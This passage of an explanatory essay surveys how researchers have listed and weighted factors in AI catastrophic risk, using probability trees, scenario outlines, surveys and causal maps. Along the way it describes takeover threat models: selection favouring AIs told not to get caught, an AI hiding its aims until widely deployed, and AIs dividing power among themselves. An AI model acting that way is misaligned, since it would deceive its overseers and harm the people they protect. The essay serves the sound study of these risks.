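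Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, developed this into a general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and differs in how well it spreads. AIs do all three, since companies adapt them to different tasks and copy the most successful. In his example, one company tells its AI not to break the law, and a less careful company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will usually do better. Hendrycks concluded that even if some developers build safe AIs, more selfish AIs will outcompete them.

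If 1% of AIs are unscrupulous and each generation of them leaves 10% more copies than the others, they will be about half the population after 48 generations and more than 99% after 100. Hendrycks noted that millions of AI generations might fit into a human lifetime. In that case, the fact that 99% of AIs were safe at the start would be weak evidence about the world a few years later.

But which AIs spread depends on who selects them. People have bred dogs to be friendly for thousands of years, and customers, insurers and courts could favor AIs that obey the law. If regulators found and removed 10% of the unscrupulous AIs in each generation, those AIs' 10% advantage would become a 1% disadvantage (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and they would slowly die out. An AI could also copy its values exactly, which would leave less variation for selection to act on. Hendrycks himself proposed careful design of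 AIs' motivations, limits on what they can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. These institutions would have to cover nearly everyone, because any country that stayed out could run the more profitable AIs. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2008 that a good future needs certain stable properties everywhere, even without a singleton.

### The people who give the orders

A single winner isn't safe either, especially if the winner is a person. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company, a country or one individual might use AI to take control of the world. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An army of robots trained to obey one person would remove this check. A leading AI company might even build such an army itself if robots and factories were multiplying fast enough.

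The leader in AI could become overwhelmingly richer than everyone else, without attacking them or making them poorer, by claiming the resources of the solar system first. AI that watched for dissent and carried out orders without ever changing its loyalties could then keep the leader in power far longer than any dictatorship in history has lasted.

The single winner's 60% in the earlier example now combines two separate chances. If the AI has an 80% chance of obeying its owner, and the owner has a 75% chance of being good, the chance of a good world is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Better technical work can raise only the first number, so even if engineers made obedience certain, a quarter of single winners would still be bad. Forethought wants to keep data centers and chip production spread across democratic countries and to give many parties access to the best AI.

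*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes drawbacks to spreading power. One is the pressure to cut corners on safety, and another is that reckless groups may do better at blackmail. A group that doesn't care whether it survives can credibly threaten to release a plague, but a government that cares about its citizens can't, because the plague would kill them. The paper suggests that an insect-sized killer drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. If such weapons become cheap and nobody finds a defense, the ten-winner world moves towards the 0.6% row of the table.

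AI might also make bargaining more reliable. Two countries could build automated armies that verifiably can't break a treaty, or let AI negotiators exchange secrets, agree on a deal, and forget everything else. But these methods could also make a bad agreement permanent, and countries would need to have them ready before the danger arrived.

### More than one attempt

Now that several companies are at a similar level, more people assume there will be many powerful AIs, and some argue for it. One reason is that developers learned to control language models mostly by trial and error. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out in advance how to make GPT-4 behave, since almost nobody expected systems like it. If the first powerful AI can take over the world, its makers get only one attempt; otherwise, they can study its faults and fix them in the next one. If each attempt has an independent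 60% chance of success and failures do no lasting damage, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 94%. But this only helps if somebody recognizes the failures. If an AI hid its aims until many copies were in use, its makers would use their three attempts to fix other faults.

Many AIs could also keep a bad one in check, much as societies survive despite having some criminals. This works better the less harm a single AI can do, and it requires the other AIs to be willing to act and to have enough combined power. Suppose the leader of ten AIs is 50% more capable than each of the others. Any two of them can outmatch it if their capabilities add up, so it has good reason to cooperate. But if strong feedback makes the leader 11 times as capable as each rival, as in the earlier example with two developers, all nine together are still weaker. In strategy games, players usually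 unite against whoever is winning, but sometimes they do it too late.

A coalition of AIs that stopped one of its members from taking over would not necessarily protect people. It might divide the world's resources according to each AI's power, and most humans would have very little power by then.

Secure data centers and good protection against biological weapons would make it harder for a dangerous AI to take control, but also harder for a trustworthy one to disarm its dangerous rivals. People who work on these defenses therefore make a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not they think that world is safer.

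## Scenario outlines and probability trees, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on the forum LessWrong, worked backward from possible outcomes, whereas Hanson had found his factors by studying competitions and working forward to see who would dominate. Dai imagined looking at every possible future, picking out those in which humanity or its values survived the arrival of superintelligence, and tracing how each one came about. He then listed the scenarios that seemed "not completely disastrous" and had more than a negligible chance. He thought the question of which future people should aim for was separate and logically came second.

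### Which kind of mind comes first

Dai divided the scenarios by what first surpasses ordinary human intelligence. It might be an uploaded mind, also called a brain emulation. One group of uploads might make itself superintelligent and then take over the world. Or many uploads might act together as a "superorganism", take over without getting any smarter, and then take their time improving themselves or building a safe AI. Or uploads might compete with one another and nobody takes over.

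Enhanced humans might also come first. Dai imagined a government cloning a million John von Neumanns, or parents gradually buying better genes for their children. He also considered drugs and direct connections between brains and computers. He left open whether the enhanced people would then choose to develop uploading or AI.

He went into more detail about AI that programmers write from scratch:

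| Factor | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Scale of the project | International, national, large corporation, small organization |
| Secrecy | Anything from totally open to totally secret |
| Why the AI behaves well | Three kinds of plan, four kinds of luck |
| Takeoff | One AI pulls ahead, or many advance together |

Counting only the two extremes of secrecy gives 4 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 112 scenarios. Some are much less plausible than others. For instance, it would be hard to keep an international project totally secret.

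A project's level of secrecy may also change over time. In a later forum discussion, one reader argued that an open project would develop the necessary theory faster, but that openness looked like a bad idea once somebody was close to building the AI. The best plan might therefore be to start openly and become secret at some point. It is hard to know when to switch, because nobody can take back what they have published.

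The three plans differ in how much the programmers decide themselves. The programmers could write the AI's goals by hand, tell it to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, or teach it to do philosophy and let it discover what is good.

The four kinds of luck need no such plan. There might be an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, or different minds might tend to develop similar values. AIs that compete with one another might respect human property because they want a system of property for themselves, an idea Dai credited to Hanson. An AI might also keep a bargain with minds it has never met, reasoning that they will treat others well only if minds like itself do the same. Readers discussed a story in which an AI makes such a bargain and leaves alone any species that might one day build a superintelligence. But by one reader's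 account, it makes no such promise to its own creators, since it already knows that nobody on its planet built a superintelligence before it.

Working backward from good endings can help people notice possibilities, but it can't show which features make a good ending more likely. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, and a secret project builds the AI in 80% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Anyone who looked only at the good futures would see secrecy in most of them and might recommend it. But a secret project would have a 47% chance of ending well, compared with 67% for an open one.

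### What readers added

One reader pointed out that competition between uploads might not last, because one could later take over or somebody could build an AI that improved itself explosively. Dai added both possibilities. Another reader suggested that people might escape by sending ships in every direction at nearly the speed of light, so that no disaster could catch them all. Someone else asked about a natural limit on how fast an AI can improve itself. A reply pointed out that an AI that improved slowly might still become superintelligent eventually, and people would then need some other reason to expect it to spare them.

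The most important objection was to the main division, between human enhancement and AI. One reader argued that these were not alternatives, since people already used machines to think better and would continue to as the machines improved. Dai proposed checking how capable enhanced humans are when machines on their own first exceed them in total intelligence, power and wealth. If those humans are far above today's level, enhancement came first. The reader answered that a person with a robot army differs very little in practice from a robot army, and that the person gradually becomes unnecessary without anyone being able to say exactly when.

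Dai replied that two things can help each other and still arrive at different times. For example, genetic engineering might produce much cleverer people before AI had advanced very far. But he agreed that some cases would be too close to call, and added a fourth heading for humans and AI developing together. The reader seems right about tools such as search engines and AI assistants, which improve whenever AI does. Cloning and embryo selection don't depend on AI in the same way, so it still makes sense to ask whether they or advanced AI will come first.

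### Smart enough to build it, not smart enough to make it safe

In a second post that year, Dai considered whether people should work on AI directly or enhance people first. He assumed that humanity would eventually need a safe superintelligence, because today's situation, with nothing smarter than a human, was unlikely to last for billions of years. The choice depended on how hard a safe AI is to build. If it takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, he wrote, there is little point in starting with AI.

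Dai's argument makes the ability of the builders a structural factor. He thought humans were at best just barely smart enough to build a dangerous superintelligence. A safe one has to meet all the same requirements and more, so he thought it would be surprising if both took the same minimum intelligence to build. If a safe one takes more, some builders will be smart enough to build a dangerous superintelligence but not a safe one.

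He also thought the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident would rise and then fall as the builders got smarter. A simple model shows why. Let a be the builders' ability, B the chance that they can build a superintelligence at all, and S the chance that it is safe if they do:

B = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

S = 1/(1 + e^(3−a))

The chance of a dangerous AI is B × (1 − S). With these invented curves, the results are:

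| Ability | No superintelligence | Dangerous one | Safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |

Dai proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of von Neumann's ability, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. He thought that if enhancement went wrong, the resulting future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values.

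If people today are near 0, as Dai's "just barely" implies, the table suggests that a small improvement would take them to the most dangerous part of the curve. His plan requires a large improvement and for everyone else to hold off in the meantime.

Dai expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to neglect safety to save time. But one reader argued that getting a generation of geniuses to care about AI risk is itself a problem of giving powerful minds the right goals, and that the geniuses might decide to speed AI up.

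### Inflating a bird

Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued for working on AI directly, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He compared enhancing a human brain to enlarging a bird until it was the size of a Boeing 747. Enlarging the bird might be possible, but building the 747 would be easier, and enlarging the bird safely would require the same theory of flight.

Uploading was his extreme case. Simulating every relevant detail of a brain takes far more computing power than the brain itself has, and the scans would show researchers in great detail how the brain works. He argued that by the time anyone could upload a person and sanely upgrade them, somebody else would have had more than enough computing power, and probably enough science, to build an AI. Brains also didn't evolve to be modified. Changing the balance of a few chemicals can bring on schizophrenia, and an enhanced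 person who went mad might be clever enough to build a self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky thought smaller enhancements were safer but not very useful. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 gives the world nothing new, since many people already have that IQ and could be hired. He also expected regulators to block experiments on humans, and noted that even geniuses take years to learn their subject.

Yudkowsky thought waiting for enhanced humans was riskier than working on safe AI, because waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement, while working on safe AI would do no harm if enhancement turned out to be much easier. Dai answered that this left out a plausible case, in which enhancement and dangerous AI are about equally hard and safe AI is much harder. Work on safe AI would then take money and talent away from enhancement, and its ideas might leak to people who cared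 less about safety. It would also be awkward to campaign against building AI while building one.

Dai suggested that researchers could limit the damage by choosing subjects of little use for building a dangerous AI. He thought the study of what makes something good was fairly harmless. Work on how an AI should handle uncertainty about mathematics, however, would help any AI, safe or not.

Other readers disputed the idea of a fixed threshold. One argued that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, and that nobody needed better brains to get from windmills to space shuttles. Another listed probability theory, utility theory and the formal study of causality as advances of the past 500 years, and expected at least one more such breakthrough per century. Dai replied that enhancement or uploading would probably arrive within 100 years anyway, so a project that needed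 several centuries was not a real alternative. He also thought a slightly less intelligent species might have invented windmills and then stopped, since space shuttles require higher mathematics.

Accumulated knowledge can also make things worse. If it helps people build AI of any kind more than it helps them make AI safe, B rises faster than S, and the same builders become more dangerous over time without becoming less intelligent.

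The delay in Dai's plan is the hardest part to arrange. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing one down usually takes a large political movement, and stopping it may require everybody. He compared a world where anyone can build an AI to dealing cards from a deck, because someone eventually turns over the ace of clubs. A few laboratories and willing parents would be enough for enhancement itself, but for it to happen in time to matter, most of the world's AI developers would have to wait for the children to grow up.

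Events have supported Yudkowsky on speed. One reader of Dai's outline expected the first children selected as embryos for intelligence to be grown up within 30 years. A child conceived that way in 2011 would now be about 15, so even a program that began immediately would not yet have produced an adult researcher, and AI developers did not wait for one. This doesn't show that people could make AI safe without enhancement, which was Dai's main concern.

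### If everyone gets smarter

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, took up the dispute in September 2013 in his series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He doubted that safe AI required enhanced humans, and thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing anyone doing the easier job of building a dangerous AI. If they failed, he expected it to be because they reasoned poorly and lacked philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that either ability improves much above an IQ of about 140.

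Muehlhauser was more concerned about who would use the enhancement. A method that works would probably spread to everyone, including people building AI without much thought for safety. Suppose dangerous AI is 40 years away and safe AI is 60. If enhancement doubles everyone's speed, the waits shrink to 20 and 30 years, and dangerous AI still arrives first. Enhancement changes the order only if it helps safety work more, perhaps because that work depends more on insight and less on computing power and trial and error. In this example, the speedup for safe AI researchers would have to be more than 1.5 times everyone else's.

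Keeping the method secret would also change the order, but Muehlhauser thought that would be very hard. He imagined one exception, a treatment that gave its users a 10% chance of cancer. People devoted to safe AI might take it while most AI researchers refused.

One reader wrote that he should instead be asking how often a team that believes it has built a safe AI is right, because the team may get only one attempt. Ordinary researchers might well be able to build a safe AI, the reader said, but a smarter team might take just as long and make fewer fatal mistakes.

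### Twenty-five questions

Earlier in the series, Muehlhauser had tried to collect the open problems in a list of 25 questions, published on 1 April 2012 in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The list includes several of the structural factors that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. He asked how to reduce the risk of an arms race, how fast takeoff would be, and how far intelligence depends on content or on algorithms. He also asked how much a team building a safe AI must spend on security, how anyone could be sure that the team was altruistic, and how hard it would be to stabilize the world so that the team could work slowly.

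Many entries in *AI Risk & Opportunity* were about how a small community should use its money and time, including how to recruit people and which problems were safe to discuss in public. Muehlhauser put them in no particular order and didn't show which answers depended on which, though the right advice on one question often depends on the answer to another. For example, publishing research may be wise if takeoff will be slow but dangerous if it will be fast.

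Dai added notes to two of the questions. He suggested that the people who come up with strategic ideas should perhaps not decide the overall strategy, since they might give their own ideas too much weight. He also asked whether there was a better way to combine several people's probability estimates.

### Turning factors into branches

Muehlhauser next made a probability tree, a diagram that splits each uncertain event into its possible outcomes and gives each outcome a probability. He began with a single split, over which of five events would come first, and assigned illustrative probabilities: 1% for a safe AI, 52% for an unsafe one, 7% for uploading, 35% for "doom" and 5% for anything else. These add up to 100% because the five events are mutually exclusive and meant to cover every possibility.

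Anyone can extend such a tree by adding later branches for what happens after an event, such as the arrival of uploading, and earlier branches for what might bring it about. Muehlhauser's example of an earlier event was a "private push", in which somebody outside government who cares about safety invests at least $30 billion in uploading within 30 years. Each final branch gets a score for how good its outcome is, with zero for doom.

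A short probability tree can combine two factors, the size of the leading developer's lead and the speed of takeoff. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leading developer is more than a year ahead. The chance of a fast takeoff is 50% if the lead is that long and 20% if it is shorter. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it, so the chance of a long lead and a fast takeoff is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If that future has a 40% chance of ending well, it adds 0.15 × 0.4, or 6 percentage points, to the total chance of a good outcome.

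| Lead | Takeoff | Chance of this path | Chance it ends well | Added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Fast | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Long | Slow | 15% | 70% | 10.5% |
| Short | Fast | 14% | 30% | 4.2% |
| Short | Slow | 56% | 80% | 44.8% |
| All | | 100% | | 65.5% |

The total matters less than how much each number affects it. Halving the chance of a long lead raises the total to about 68%, while halving the chance of a fast takeoff on both branches raises it to about 71%. Someone who believed these figures and could do either with the same effort should work on reducing the chance of a fast takeoff. Unlike Hanson's list, a tree requires a weight for each factor.

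### What a tree hides

People can easily lose track of how the factors depend on one another. In the example, the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 29%. Someone who used that average on both branches would put the chance of a long lead and a fast takeoff at under 9%, when it is 15%.

The error can be much larger in longer chains. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, and an author gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 1.6%. But suppose the author is evenly split between two views, one in which every step has a 90% chance and one in which every step has a 10% chance. The chance of disaster is then about 27%. The first few steps, if they happen, are strong evidence for the pessimistic view, so the author should have given the later steps much more than a 50% chance.

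*AI Probability Trees* summarizes a well-known later tree of this form, from a paper by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps, with chances of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith no longer fully endorses these figures. The tree also covers only one kind of catastrophe, so the 5% excludes other dangers from AI, such as a dictator using a perfectly obedient AI to rule the world.

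Another entry in *AI Probability Trees* gives the researcher Katja Grace's tree, which has different branches. She began with the chance that AI tools will let a civil service department run with a hundredth of its staff by 2040, and then asked how far AIs with goals of their own will control such tools, whether they will achieve those goals, and whether the goals will be bad. Her first four figures multiply to about 16%. Unlike Carlsmith's six steps, her tree has a branch for whether policy will delay advanced AI by ten years. The two trees divide up the future differently, so comparing Carlsmith's 5% with Grace's 16% doesn't show whether or where they disagree.

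Missing branches are harder to correct than inaccurate probabilities. Dai's readers found several missing branches in an outline he had thought about carefully. *We made a map of the doom debate* reports that building a later interactive tree helped its developers notice possibilities they had not considered. Muehlhauser's "other" branch at least leaves room for such possibilities, but nobody can estimate its probability by examining the scenarios in it, because they have not been identified.

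Putting a broad category such as "unsafe AI" on a single branch also hides differences within it. One reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that some unsafe AIs would come from people trying to build a safe one, and that these would be quite different from the rest. More work on safe AI might make these AIs more likely and the others less likely.

Another reader suggested replacing the tree with a graph, in which several paths can lead to the same event without the author redrawing it. A later thesis chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, describes how Carlsmith's argument can take this form, with arrows showing which conditions each step depends on. Someone still has to estimate how strong each dependence is. The arrows also can't form a loop, so to include recursive self-improvement, an author has to draw each round separately, with this year's AI leading to next year's research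 and so on.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that a tree with many variables soon becomes enormous, and said a full version was too large a project for him. One participant in the discussion worried that so many made-up probabilities might not help. The research group Convergence Analysis later recommended adding scenario planning to forecasting, arguing that neither experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. Scenario planning lets people look for measures that work tolerably well in several futures without first deciding how likely each is.

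In early 2013 Muehlhauser moved his focus from strategy to technical research. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), he said he did this partly because nobody else seemed likely to do the technical work. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build a safe AI.

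## Later lists of factors, 2018 to 2026

Hanson, Dai and Muehlhauser wrote mainly for the readers of a few blogs and forums. By the late 2010s governments were publishing national plans for AI, and university researchers had begun to write for the officials working on them. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, published a research agenda for the new field of AI governance. Its three parts covered what AI might be able to do; the politics among firms, governments, researchers and the public; and the institutions people would ideally create to manage the arrival of advanced AI. Hanson's list had dealt only with how far one competitor might pull ahead, which was one of many questions in Dafoe's agenda.

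### Accidents, misuse and structure

Around 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually sorted AI's dangers into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses a system to do harm, for example by faking a recording of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as the engineer's mistake or the criminal's decision. They proposed looking at structure as well, meaning the incentives and circumstances under which people make choices. A danger is structural to the extent that it would be about as large even if any one person behaved better.

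They gave the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More skilled engineers might have built a better brake, but they would have been under the same pressure to switch it off.

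AI can also change the structure around it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missile submarines, a country that feared losing them would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that a resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. AI would have made the war more likely even though nobody had misused it or had an accident with it.

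The boundaries between the groups are unclear. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one side argued that a disaster caused by negligence isn't an accident. The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, acknowledges that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash involved both careless engineering and commercial pressure, so classifying it under only one of them leaves out the other. It seems more useful to ask how much ill will, incompetence and incentives each contribute to a danger.

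### What follows for governance

In 2020 Dafoe explained what this meant for people who wanted to reduce the danger. He described three pictures of advanced AI: a single agent far more capable than anybody else, a varied population of AI systems, and a general-purpose technology like electricity. People who expect the single agent soon should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. If AI is more like electricity, harm could arise in many ways, so experts on trade, antitrust law and nuclear weapons can also help. Dafoe noted that reducing smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy, even though smoking comes much earlier in the chain of causes.

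Dafoe also thought the pressure to cut corners on safety was part of a more general pattern, in which fierce competition pushes people to give up privacy, equality or anything else they value if doing so improves their chances of winning. One reader objected that competition often makes products safer, because customers pay for safe cars. The reader admitted that this doesn't always happen, since only 2% of buyers took seat belts when Ford sold them as a $27 option. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win. He added that the pressure depends on how much a competitor can improve its chances with extra effort, so it is strong when competitors are level and weak for one that is far ahead or far behind.

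Dafoe didn't expect anybody to write a workable plan for the international control of AI years in advance. Those who tried to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 faced espionage, misunderstandings and difficult personalities that no earlier plan could have covered. He estimated that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from training experts and giving them connections and credibility, rather than from the answers they publish.

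### Thirty-five things that could go wrong

Wei Dai published another list in 2019, in a post called *The Main Sources of AI Risk*. He wanted it to be complete enough that avoiding everything on it would remove most of the existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. He wrote down 26 sources in a couple of hours and asked readers what he had missed. Some are structural, such as a race that leaves too little time for safety work, poor coordination between countries, and computing power that is too cheap. Many others are mistakes in an AI's goals or in its designers' philosophy. One entry, "mind crime", covers AIs that run simulations detailed enough for the simulated minds to suffer.

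By August 2021 the list had 35 entries. The additions included concentration of power among the people who oversee AI, persuasive AI that ruins public debate, and research tools that let many people build weapons of mass destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader who had offered to maintain the list, became its coauthor so he could edit it. He soon reported that he had made only one or two edits, far short of the encyclopedia he had imagined. Years later he suggested turning the list into a huge Venn diagram, which would at least show where the entries overlap.

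Dai wanted to emphasize that any one of many things could cause a disaster. Suppose there are 35 independent dangers, each with a 2% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one does is 51%, and removing one danger reduces it only to 50%. Dai's entries aren't independent, since some are causes of others, but the example shows why fixing them one at a time could be frustrating. One reader recommended simple measures that deal with several entries at once, such as an AI that inspects code for harm before running it, and thought they were also more likely to work against dangers nobody had listed. Another reader replied that a thorough inspection might be as dangerous as running the code.

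### Fifteen million futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), all at the US National Intelligence University, applied morphological analysis to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. This method starts by describing each possible future as a combination of one option from each of several lists. They divided risk into misuse, accidents, structural risk and "agential" risk, which comes from AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

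They began by choosing 14 dimensions:

- **Technology:** capability, how widely AI spreads, speed of takeoff, type of AI, what might suddenly speed it up, and when it arrives
- **Society:** race dynamics, the dominant kind of risk, and the main technical safety problem
- **Control:** safety methods, who develops the AI, the region, international governance, and corporate governance

They then gave each dimension three or four possible conditions. For race dynamics, these were cooperation, isolation, monopolization and an arms race. Ten dimensions have three conditions and four have four, so the number of combinations is:

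3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544

(Kilian and colleagues put the number of conditions at 47, but this calculation and their table of results both contain 46.)

The next step is to remove futures that combine conditions that can't occur together. This only requires checking pairs of conditions, not reading all 15 million futures, because ruling out a pair removes every future that contains it. The 46 conditions form 981 pairs from different dimensions. For example, someone who thought strong international governance ruled out an arms race could remove about 1.26 million futures, a twelfth of the total, with one decision. Kilian and colleagues gave the example of removing a condition matched with itself, which is a much weaker test.

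They also surveyed people in AI companies, universities, government and online forums. They received 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on its impact on security and stability, a question many experts found harder to answer. These are some of the average ratings out of 100:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 88 | 45 |
| Arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI that seeks influence | 84 | 65 |
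| One small group controls advanced AI | 75 | 38 |
| Several powers have it | 56 | 66 |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 33 |
| International cooperation | 13 | 37 |

Finally, Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions, used a computer program to group pairs with similar scores, and developed the groups into scenarios.

The respondents worried more about a fast takeoff or a single dominant group than about a world with several powers, which they thought was more likely. Of the timing options, they rated advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years as the most likely, at 66. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and many researchers would now choose a much earlier date.

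The ratings aren't probabilities, since those for the three periods in which AI might arrive (under 20 years, 20 to 40, and over 40) add up to 151 rather than 100. Averaging the ratings can also make a combination seem more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. A fast takeoff with an arms race averages 56, but a fast takeoff alone is rated 45. If the two were independent, the figure for both would be 30. The method can therefore be used to find combinations that people haven't thought about, but not to estimate how likely they are.

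Kilian and colleagues also looked for correlations between factors and found, for instance, a strong negative one (−0.9) between international governance and the factors that might suddenly speed AI up. But they correlated people's ratings, so this is evidence of how respondents thought about AI rather than of how one factor affects another.

### Maps of disagreement

Two experts can agree that one AI project might dominate the world but disagree about almost everything that leads up to it. A causal map, like the graph one of Muehlhauser's readers wanted instead of his tree, can show which of their disagreements matter. Its makers draw arrows between the disputed claims and decide how strongly each claim depends on the others. Experts can then give probabilities for the claims at the start of the map, and a computer calculates the other probabilities.

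Suppose a map has three claims: AI progress will include a big jump, the leader's secrets will leak quickly, and one project will dominate. Everyone agrees that the chance of domination is 50% with a jump and no leak, 30% with a jump and a leak, and 5% without a jump. Anna thinks a jump has a 10% chance and a leak an 80% chance. Ben thinks a jump has a 70% chance and a leak a 50% chance.

| Probabilities used | Chance that one project dominates |
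|---|---|
| Anna's | 7.9% |
| Anna's, with Ben's figure for leaks | 8.5% |
| Anna's, with Ben's figure for a jump | 25.3% |
| Ben's | 29.5% |

Anna and Ben could argue about leaks all day and hardly get any closer to agreeing. A crux is a claim, like the one about jumps, that would settle much of a dispute if people agreed on it.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map, which grew out of a diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It has six main parts:

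- what analogies and general assumptions suggest about AI
- the routes to human-level AI
- how fast capabilities will grow after that, including through self-improvement
- whether training will produce AIs with goals that differ from those their developers trained them for
- how much different kinds of safety research will help
- how people might lose control

The project's software can include probabilities, but collecting them from experts was a later stage of the plan. Without them, the map shows what people disagree about but not which disagreements affect the result most.

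Drawing such a map by hand takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), a thesis, presents a system in which language models do it. They turn a written argument into a hierarchy of claims, then add probabilities and combine everything into a network. This could make many writers' views much easier to compare. But when a writer says something is "quite likely", the model has to assign a number, and the writer may not agree with it.

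### Lists from 2025 and 2026

The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, a division close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. Its systemic risks include job losses and harm to privacy and the environment. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations panel. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers only six catastrophic risks, compares them on seven dimensions, and traces each step by step from hazard to harm.

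Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "grand challenges", developments that would force people to make important and nearly irreversible choices in quick succession. They include new weapons, takeovers by people or AI, claims to resources in space, and the rights of digital beings. Unlike most lists of dangers, this one also includes opportunities, such as using AI to help societies reason and make decisions together.

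Forethought expects advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and uses the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate how hard this would be to manage. At ten times the speed, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. But people may not speed up along with technology, which Forethought compares to living through the past century at its normal pace while being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

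Forethought also asks which challenges people could leave for later AI systems to solve. People will have to deal with any that arrive before those systems are trustworthy. They also need to start early on agreements to share power, because a country is more likely to sign one before it knows who will win. This gives readers some idea of which challenges to work on first, even without numerical weights.

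Genewein and colleagues asked instead what might slow AI down after it reaches human level. They listed seven bottlenecks, each with something that might overcome it:

| Bottleneck | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations and data made by AI |
| Rising demand for money, chips and energy | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New research, perhaps with AI's help |
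| Research gets harder | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
| AI can't form new basic concepts | Many AIs working together, or learning from the physical world |
| People can't judge superhuman work | AI that helps with testing |
| Deliberate slowdown | Economic pressure and international races |

To explain the problem with concepts, they imagined a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They thought such a model was very unlikely to be able to work out general relativity. They were less worried about research getting harder. At recent rates of progress, after little more than a year a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money, enough to match the 18-fold rise in chip research. Those AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

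Genewein and colleagues left open how important each bottleneck is. Their list doesn't show whether overcoming a bottleneck would be good. A data shortage that delays medical discoveries by two years may also give people two more years to prepare for dangerous AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, meant to weight the risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of everybody's answers, and can then revise their own. Participants rated the severity of each risk from negligible to catastrophic in ten areas of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy. They did so for two scenarios, one in which organizations carry on as they are and one in which they take reasonable, cost-effective precautions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts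 expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization.

The researchers could track the response rate for two of their recruitment methods, and 163 of the 826 experts invited through those methods (20%) completed the survey. People who choose to work on AI risk and take the time to answer questions about it may be more worried than others who understand AI equally well.

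### The lists side by side

| List | Starting question | Method | Number of factors | Directions given? | Weights given? | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | How far will the winner pull ahead? | Comparison with product markets | 15 | Mostly | No | Past economic transitions |
| Dai, 2011 | Which futures end well? | Working backward from outcomes | 4 headings | No | No | Readers' objections |
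| Muehlhauser, 2012 | What do we need to find out? | Collecting open questions | 25 questions | No | No | Nothing, since it makes no predictions |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | What do accidents and misuse leave out? | Examples | 3 kinds of cause | In the examples | No | Individual cases |
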